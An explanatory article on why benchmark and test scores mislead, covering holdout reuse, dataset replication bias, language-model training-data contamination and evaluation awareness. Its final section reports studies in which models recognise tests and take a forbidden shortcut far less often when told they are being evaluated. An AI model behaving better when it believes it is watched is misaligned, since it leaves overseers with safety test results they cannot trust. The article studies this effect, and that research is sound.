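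For each hypothesis, the program compares the average scores on the training and holdout sets. Suppose the threshold is 4 points and a classifier is right on 63% of the training points. If it is right on 62% of the holdout points, the program returns the training figure, 63%, and the analyst learns only that the two are close. If it is right on 51%, the program returns 51% plus a small random number and subtracts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning results. The program also adds noise to the threshold so that analysts cannot find its exact value by trial and error.

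The noise makes the program differentially private, meaning that changing any single holdout point barely changes the probabilities of the program's answers. An analyst who sees only these answers cannot learn enough about individual points to fit a hypothesis to them.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 training points, 10,000 holdout points and 10,000 features, all unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then built a classifier from a vote of the 500 best. With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The close agreement between the two sets would normally suggest no overfitting. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within the tolerance of the true value. In a second experiment,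 where 20 of the features carried a real signal, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

A related method by the same team, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers, and its guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers. If the analyst's next hypothesis depends only on the answers so far, there can be no more hypotheses than sequences. For 1,000 unrestricted answers there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, and using this number as M in the bound for M candidates gives a margin of 19 percentage points with 10,000 holdout examples. If at most five of the answers may be "yes, this overfits", there are only about 8 × 10¹² sequences, and the margin is 4 percentage points.

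Thresholdout's formal guarantee requires far more holdout data than testing hypotheses fixed in advance. With the constants in the theorem, 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 10 percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one require about 1.7 million holdout examples. For 1,000 hypotheses fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 530. Dwork and colleagues used much lower settings in their experiments than the proof needs, so their good results are evidence from simulation rather than an application of the theorem.

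### A noisy measure of difficulty

If reuse explains little of the drop, the new images must be harder in some way. Recht and colleagues found evidence for this on ImageNet by drawing two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures. All the pictures in the three sets had correct labels, but accuracy rose with average selection frequency. The set with matched selection frequencies averaged 0.73, and accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower on average than on the original test set. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower on a set that averaged 0.85, and 2.1 points higher on one made from the most frequently selected pictures, which averaged 0.93.

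The original images averaged 0.71 in the same measurements, so the matched set should, if anything, have been slightly easier. But Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it was harder, because the selection frequencies were noisy.

They compare the problem to matching two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Somebody flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. The kept coins match the rigged ones on those flips, but they will average five heads on the next ten.

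The same thing happens with pictures if the pool contains more difficult ones than ImageNet does. Suppose that easy pictures have a true selection frequency of 80% and hard ones 50%. In ImageNet 80% of the pictures are easy, and in the Flickr pool only 20% are. Ten workers look at a picture and seven select it. This happens with probability 0.201 for an easy picture and 0.117 for a hard one. By Bayes' rule, the picture is easy with probability

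0.8 × 0.201/(0.8 × 0.201 + 0.2 × 0.117) = 0.87

if it comes from ImageNet, but only 0.30 if it comes from Flickr. The average true selection frequencies are therefore 76% and 59%, although both pictures had the same reading of 70%. The readings are unbiased for each picture, but selecting pictures by their readings introduces a bias.

Using more workers per picture reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In a simple model by Engstrom and colleagues, the true frequencies follow beta distributions (a family on the range from 0 to 1), and the rebuilt set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the Flickr distribution. With n workers per picture, the intended distribution makes up n/(n + α + β) of the mixture, where α and β describe the Flickr pool. For α = β = 2, this is 71% with 10 workers and 91% with 40.

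Engstrom and colleagues then showed each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the rebuilt set, so the rebuilt set's apparent advantage of 2 points became a deficit of 4.5. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the team paid workers more and accepted only those with good records. The bias also appears in the first team's data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

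The first team had checked the match using the same measurements they had used to choose the images. This is the same mistake as evaluating a model on the data used to select it.

Engstrom and colleagues estimated the drop without this bias by reweighting the new images to match the old ones in true selection frequency. When they treated the frequencies measured with 40 workers as exact, the average drop fell from 11.7 to 5.7 points. The jackknife, which estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time, lowered it to 4.6. A statistical model of the true frequencies gave 3.6 ± 1.5 points, so about 8 of the original 11.7 points come from the mismatch in selection frequency.

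The 3.6-point estimate depends on the form of that model, although the other two methods also reduce the gap. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that more of the gap would disappear if they could account for differences between workers, some of whom select more pictures of every kind. The rest may come from both test-set reuse and other changes in the images. The correction also lowers the slope between old and new accuracy to 1.01 ± 0.09, so later models gain about as much on the new images as on the old. They would gain less on the new images if progress had come from adapting to the test set.

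None of this explains the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the students who labelled those images did not produce selection frequencies. Recht and colleagues found that people classified the new CIFAR-10 images about as accurately as the old ones, which suggests that the new images are harder only for the models.

### Telling the CIFAR-10 images apart

A two-sample test can check whether the old and new CIFAR-10 images differ without using any image classifier's accuracy. Recht and colleagues tried a partition classifier, which found no significant difference. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with six tests in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, training each test on about 1,000 images from each set and applying it to about as many.

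At the 5% level, the tests rejected the hypothesis of a common distribution between 17% and 74% of the time. The highest rate came from Liu and colleagues' own method, a version of maximum mean discrepancy in which a neural network learns the similarity measure. A test based on the accuracy of a partition classifier rejected the hypothesis 45% of the time, so the earlier failure to find a difference is unsurprising.

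The images therefore come from different distributions. The tests do not show that this difference lowered accuracy, because a detectable difference can be harmless, as with the sixes in MNIST. They support the distribution-shift explanation mainly by removing an objection to it.

### What the order of the models can tell

A model's benchmark accuracy can overstate its accuracy on new images by ten points, even when the new images were collected by nearly the same procedure. Comparisons between models held up much better. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how far this extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, both on the probit scale.

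For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. R² was 0.995 for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet set, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

Where such a line exists, we can test a few models on labelled new data and predict the new accuracy of the others. In the CIFAR-10 table, VGG's z fell by 0.44. Subtracting 0.44 from the z of the best network and of random features predicts new accuracies of 95.5% and 73.2%. The measured values are 95.5% and 73.1%. This shortcut assumes a slope of 1 on the probit scale, which one would normally have to check with more models.

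The line is less useful for choosing between models with nearly equal accuracy. On ImageNet, the first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first. They had differed by 0.4 points on the old images, and both scored 72.2% on the new ones.

For some shifts, accuracy on the original distribution has no useful linear relationship with accuracy on the new one. On the tumour slides of Camelyon17-WILDS, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had between about 50% and 95% accuracy at the new hospital. The variation remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. Without augmentation, Hong's results on the same slides also varied widely between training runs.

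Miller and colleagues found other exceptions among artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, most clearly with added Gaussian noise. On photographs from wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed one line, with an R² of 0.88, and networks trained from scratch followed another, with an R² of 0.54. Comparing a pretrained network with one trained from scratch could therefore be misleading, even though comparisons among pretrained networks were fairly reliable.

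The difficulty model gives each classifier a single skill that matters equally on both datasets, which suggests that accuracies on the two datasets will fall on a line when this assumption holds. If the shift makes a second property important, such as how much the classifier relies on stain colour, accuracy on the familiar data no longer determines accuracy on the new data.

The relation can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which have no bearing on the label, can be enough to make the correlation negative. For example, suppose the outcome in a linear regression depends on one feature with variance 1, while a second, independent feature is irrelevant and has a variance of only 0.01 in the familiar data. Model A has an error of 0.5 in the first weight and gives the irrelevant feature a weight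 of 0.1. Model B has an error of 0.3 in the first weight and gives the irrelevant feature a weight of 0.4. The avoidable part of the risk is about 0.25 for A and 0.09 for B, so B looks better. If the irrelevant feature has a variance of 4 in the new data, the figures are 0.29 for A and 0.73 for B. Choosing by validation error would therefore favour the model that does worse on the new data, and a larger validation set from the familiar data would make that choice more certain.

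## Language models: benchmarks that overlap with training data or differ from real use

Anyone can check whether an ImageNet test image is also in the training set, because both sets are public. Outsiders cannot do this for most large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers first train a base model to continue text, using trillions of words from websites, books and computer code, and then train it further on worked examples and graded tasks, a stage called post-training. Few developers publish the data for either stage. Researchers compare the finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, and most benchmarks are on the public web. They treat the score as a test result, but nobody outside the company can show that a given question is new to the model.

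*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways benchmark questions can get into training data. A web crawler may copy the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its questions. Post-training datasets may include similar questions with answers, and some developers add benchmark questions on purpose. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites older checks, including one that flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as contaminated for GPT-3 and another that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, for Llama 2.

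### Copies, paraphrases and similar tasks

If the training data contains an exact copy of a benchmark question and its answer, a model can recall the answer instead of working it out. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark was in the training data, and a model answers all of those questions correctly but gets 30% of new questions wrong. Its measured error is 0.8 × 30%, or 24%. The other four-fifths of the benchmark still gives a good estimate of the error on new questions, but only someone who knows which questions were copied can calculate it.

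Paraphrases can also affect questions that were never in the training data in any form. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied what they call semantic duplicates. These are training items that differ from a test question in wording but teach a model enough to solve it. The team took Olmo 3, a model with public training data, and fine-tuned it on copies or rewritten versions of half of a benchmark's questions. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves. MuSR asks for several steps of reasoning about a short story, and MBPP consists of small programming tasks. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

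| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, same half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, same half | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | – | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Rewritten versions | 85.8 | 86.2 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | – | 48.8 |

On MuSR, training on one half of the questions helped just as much with the other half. Whether this makes the score wrong depends on the distribution of interest. The error on the other half is a fair estimate of how well the model solves MuSR stories. But people usually take such a score as evidence of reasoning in general, and the fine-tuned models did no better than before on a different set of detective puzzles. That comparison is weak, because Olmo 3 solved only 28% of those puzzles, against 24% for guessing, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement. Some of the learning did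 carry over in programming, where training on rewritten MBPP tasks raised accuracy on HumanEval, another benchmark, from 55% to 67%.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic number of duplicates. They estimate that each MBPP question has about four semantic duplicates in every 10,000 training examples, so they mixed four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR questions into 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. For each of three models, accuracy on the remaining 125 questions ended up 10 to 11 points higher than after fine-tuning on ordinary examples alone. For Olmo 3, part of this difference arose because the comparison model got worse during training. The number of duplicates per question was realistic, but the total was large, since 5% of the fine-tuning data came from one small benchmark.

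A developer can also train on similar tasks without using any test questions, for example by generating exercises in the same format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from "benchleaking", where test questions enter the training data. When questions leak, the measured error underestimates the error even on new questions of the same kind. Training on similar tasks does lower the error on that kind of question, but it is a mistake to assume that the error on other kinds has fallen too.

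### New school mathematics problems in an old style

Researchers can test whether a model has merely learned a benchmark's questions by writing new ones like them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They hired people to write problems without help from language models. After three rounds of review, they kept 1,205 problems as a new set, GSM1k, matched to GSM8k in the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers.

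The new problems seem to have matched the old ones well. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

Zhang and colleagues tested about 60 models, showing each of them five solved GSM8k training problems before every question. They then repeated the test with a different prompt, whose solved examples came from elsewhere. These are some of the results from the revised version of the paper, in per cent and percentage points:

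| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
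| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | −3.8 | 0.1 |

The standard error of a gap is about two points for models near 50% and one point for models near 90%. Yi-6B-Chat's gap is therefore far too large to be due to chance. Some of the mid-sized gaps are much smaller with the other prompt, so the figure for any single model may be unreliable.

Every classifier lost accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet, mostly because the images were harder. Here the best models of 2024 lost almost nothing, so harder problems are unlikely to explain why the others did worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the best models either had more carefully filtered training data or reasoned well enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and they doubt that the company filtered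 the data for that model alone. Even the overfitted models could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, with a gap of about six points, solved half of them.

The team tested whether memorisation caused the gap by measuring the probability each model gave to the text of the GSM8k test problems, averaged over characters. A model that has seen a text in training tends to give it a higher probability. The rank correlation between this probability and the gap was 0.36, with a p-value of 0.03. (The abstract gives 0.36 as r², but the main text gives it as the correlation itself, whose square is 0.13.) The p-value is probably too small, because models from one family share much of their training data and so aren't independent data points.

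Several models do not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but gave the test problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models gave them a high probability and had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data. Memorised test questions therefore probably explain only part of the gaps. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers trained on similar problems or used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release, a form of test-set reuse.

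### What newer models recall

GSM8k is now too easy to separate the best models, and developers have moved on to harder tasks, such as repairing software. SWE-bench Verified tests this with 500 tasks from public programming projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

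OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning still included the parameter's name and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. Each model reproduced the original programmer's fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

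The benchmark also had faulty tests. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct repairs. That share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since the team chose hard tasks, but at least 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed. Faulty tests raise the measured error and remembered repairs lower it. The two problems also interact, because a model that remembers the original repair can pass a faulty test that an equally capable model without that memory would fail.

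OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. Pass rates on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After another audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least roughly a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes. The model may have passed others through a lucky guess or a remembered solution, and the pass rate alone can't show which.

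More direct evidence comes from base models, which tend to keep writing after they have answered a question. *Benchleaking* let four of them do so on 20 benchmarks. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote further test questions in their original order, with the correct answers and, in one case, a typing error from the original. None of this text was in the prompt. The model reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and 80% of those in GSM8K. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9%, 0% and 1%.

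The team then recalculated the scores, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. This correction probably goes too far. ERNIE's score on GSM8k dropped from 91.2% to 17.2% because 80% of the problems were automatically marked wrong. The published figures imply that it solved about 92% of the reproduced problems and 86% of the others. The 86% is a much better estimate of the model's ability than 17.2%, though it may still be too high, since some of those problems may have been in the training data without appearing in the output.

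Post-trained models show similar signs. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) found that the coding model Kimi K3.1 stated rules from a benchmark's hidden tests in 23% of its attempts, though nobody had given it those rules. Its predecessor never did. Such a rule could sometimes be an informed guess, but K3.1 kept following the original rule even after the researchers edited the task to contradict it.

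### What contamination checks miss

Developers usually search their training data for long strings of text that also occur in a benchmark, and remove the matches. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several companies' published procedures on the semantic duplicates they had found in Olmo's data. The best procedure detected 6.5% of the duplicates for a set of programming contest problems and 0.3% of those for MBPP. Exact copies can also remain in the data. Olmo's post-training data contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, though Olmo's developers have since corrected the error.

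Comparing texts by meaning finds more overlap, but it requires access to the training data and a way to judge the matches. Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to judge them. When a training item posed a broader problem that included the test problem, the model missed 30% of the contest cases and 17% of the MBPP cases that people had identified.

Without the training data, one can only examine the model's behaviour. A model that assigns high probability to the test text may have seen it in training, but, as the Llemma models showed, it may also predict the text well because the wording is conventional. Completing a half-finished question is similarly weak evidence, since the first half gives clues to the second. Writing out whole questions that are not in the prompt is much stronger evidence, but it can also mislead. All four base models seemed to reproduce 13–14% of WinoGrande,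 but its sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can produce one by slightly altering the other.

Missed cases are the bigger problem. ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval but only 6% of HumanEval+, which has mostly the same problems but different reference solutions, because the team counted a match only if the solution was also identical. Such a strict rule avoids false alarms, but a low count is then weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the other questions.

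### Do new or private questions solve the problem?

A question written after a developer has finished collecting training data cannot have been copied into that data, but the next model's training data may include it. Organisers must therefore keep replacing the questions, and a new batch may differ in difficulty from the last, as the rebuilt ImageNet did from the original. If a model scores 70% in March and its successor scores 75% on new questions in June, some of the improvement may come from easier questions.

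If questions are kept private, they don't have to be replaced constantly, but researchers normally have to send them to a company to test its model. Zhang and colleagues did not publish GSM1k at first, yet they had to submit it to several companies' servers. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on it, and held back a few extra problems in case they did. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions. OpenAI's engineers could find the flaws in the two programming benchmarks only because they could read the tests.

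Neither approach addresses training on similar tasks. In the MuSR experiment, the second half of the questions was effectively private, since the fine-tuning data contained no version of them, but accuracy on them still rose by 20 points. GSM1k has the same limitation, because the gap between scores on the old and new problems reflects only learning that doesn't carry over to new problems in the same style. A model trained heavily on that style could therefore show no gap and still do worse on mathematics problems that are worded differently.

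Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also testing each model on a second benchmark from the same field. If only the first score has risen, practice on that benchmark is a likely reason. Another option is to alter familiar tasks, as MaxxBench does by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. When the *Benchleaking* team ran it, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops suggest that the models rely on knowing the original tasks, unless the alterations also made the tasks harder.

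A program can generate unlimited new mathematics questions by putting different numbers into a template. Zhang and colleagues point out that these questions cover only a small part of all possible problems. They also resemble each other closely, so a thousand questions from ten templates provide much less information than a thousand unrelated ones.

### Questions that share a passage or template

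Most published benchmark scores treat each question as an independent data point, but in many benchmarks the questions come in groups. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes using clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, for such benchmarks.

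The ordinary standard error of an average score is SE = √(Var(s)/n), where s is the score on a question and n the number of questions. The clustered version adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum includes each pair in both orders, and s̄ is the average score. If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. The effective sample size for grouped data follows from the same reasoning, but it requires a single correlation for all groups, whereas here the correction is calculated from the scores.

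If a benchmark has 100 passages with ten questions each, and a model gets every question right on half the passages and every question wrong on the rest, the ordinary standard error is 0.5/√1,000, or 1.6 percentage points. The clustered formula adds a term for pairs of questions on the same passage. Each passage has 90 ordered pairs, and in each pair the two scores' deviations from the mean multiply to 0.25. These products sum to 2,250 over all 100 passages, so the added term is 2,250/1,000², or 0.00225. The clustered standard error is then √(0.00025 + 0.00225), or 5 percentage points, the same as for 100 independent questions.

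Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The last column, calculated from these ratios, gives the number of independent questions that would be equally precise:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
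| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

Correcting for questions that share a passage widens the 95% margin for a single DROP score from ±0.9 to ±2.6 points. RACE-H, another reading test, needs hardly any correction because it has only three or four questions per passage and the scores on those questions are only weakly related. The size of the correction can't be worked out from the number of groups alone, so Miller recommends calculating it and reporting the number of groups along with the number of questions.

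Several answers by one model to the same question also form a group. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so repeating a question and averaging the scores removes some of the noise. If questions vary evenly from impossible to certain, a second answer to each reduces the variance of the average by a third, but even unlimited repetition cannot reduce it by more than two-thirds. The rest comes from which questions are in the benchmark. (The software library *evalci* (2026) attributes the threefold increase in standard errors to repeated answers, but Miller measured it for questions that share a passage.)

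When two models answer the same questions, Miller advises calculating the difference between their scores on each question and then the standard error of those differences, clustered where needed. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so the differences usually vary less than they would if the two models' scores were unrelated.

Clustering corrects only the margin of error, so the score on a leaked benchmark is still biased. The analyst also has to know which questions belong together, and a published list may not show which ones came from the same template.

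### When a model can tell a test from real use

Even new, independent questions can fail to represent real use. This matters most for safety tests, which check whether a model behaves acceptably when it could cheat or cause harm. Many current models can recognise such tests.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues as the first systematic measurement of models' ability to tell evaluations from real deployment. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and had nine leading models classify each one. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). This is the same task a partition classifier performs, except that the model being tested is the classifier.

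Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. They also found two biases in the earlier method. First, Needham and colleagues had asked every model five questions chosen because they worked well for GPT-4.1, which can lower other models' AUC by up to 0.08. Second, the results depended on which model had produced the deployment transcripts, because all the models tended to judge conversations with Claude as more genuine.

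Some of the remaining AUC may reflect how the team assembled the transcripts. Agent sessions make up 44% of the deployment transcripts but 24% of the evaluation ones. A classifier that labelled every agent session as deployment and every chat as evaluation would have an AUC of about 0.60 without detecting any signs of testing. The deployment transcripts also come from public collections, which may differ from a company's usual traffic.

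A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, or may not mention it. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of this awareness in a model's internal activity. In November 2026 the company reported such signs, linked to a concrete choice by the model, in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

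The direction and size of the change determine how far a test result is off. Suppose a model fails at a rate f₁ when it treats a situation as a test and f₀ when it does not, and that the tasks are otherwise alike. It treats a share a of the test tasks as tests, and also a share b of the real ones. The expected test error and the risk in use are then

E = a·f₁ + (1 − a)·f₀

R = b·f₁ + (1 − b)·f₀

and their difference is

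E − R = (a − b)(f₁ − f₀)

The number of test tasks does not appear in this formula. Suppose the model classifies 80% of tests and 20% of real tasks as tests, and fails on 7% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 34% of the others. The test error is then 12.4% and the risk in use is 28.6%. With a million independent test tasks, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±0.14 points, but the estimate is still about 16 points too low.

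Many differences between datasets are harmless because the model's predictions don't depend on them, as with the slant of the sixes in MNIST. But when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, its output depends on the feature that separates the test from real use. Reweighting would require knowing which test tasks the model treated as real. If it recognised every test, there would be no such tasks to give more weight to, however many tasks the testers added.

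In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment in which a task tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% without the sentence and 53% with it. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

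Recognising an evaluation does not always make a model look better than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared the behaviour of six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations with comparable decisions in production. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations, so those tests overstated the failure rate. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was testing changed the success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving it in opposite directions. This may be compatible with the result for Fable 5.2, because the added sentence also named what the benchmark measured.

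The sign of the error can thus differ between models and between tests, so no fixed correction will work for all of them. Estimating the error requires data from actual use. OpenAI has started to track the difference between evaluations and production directly. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits.
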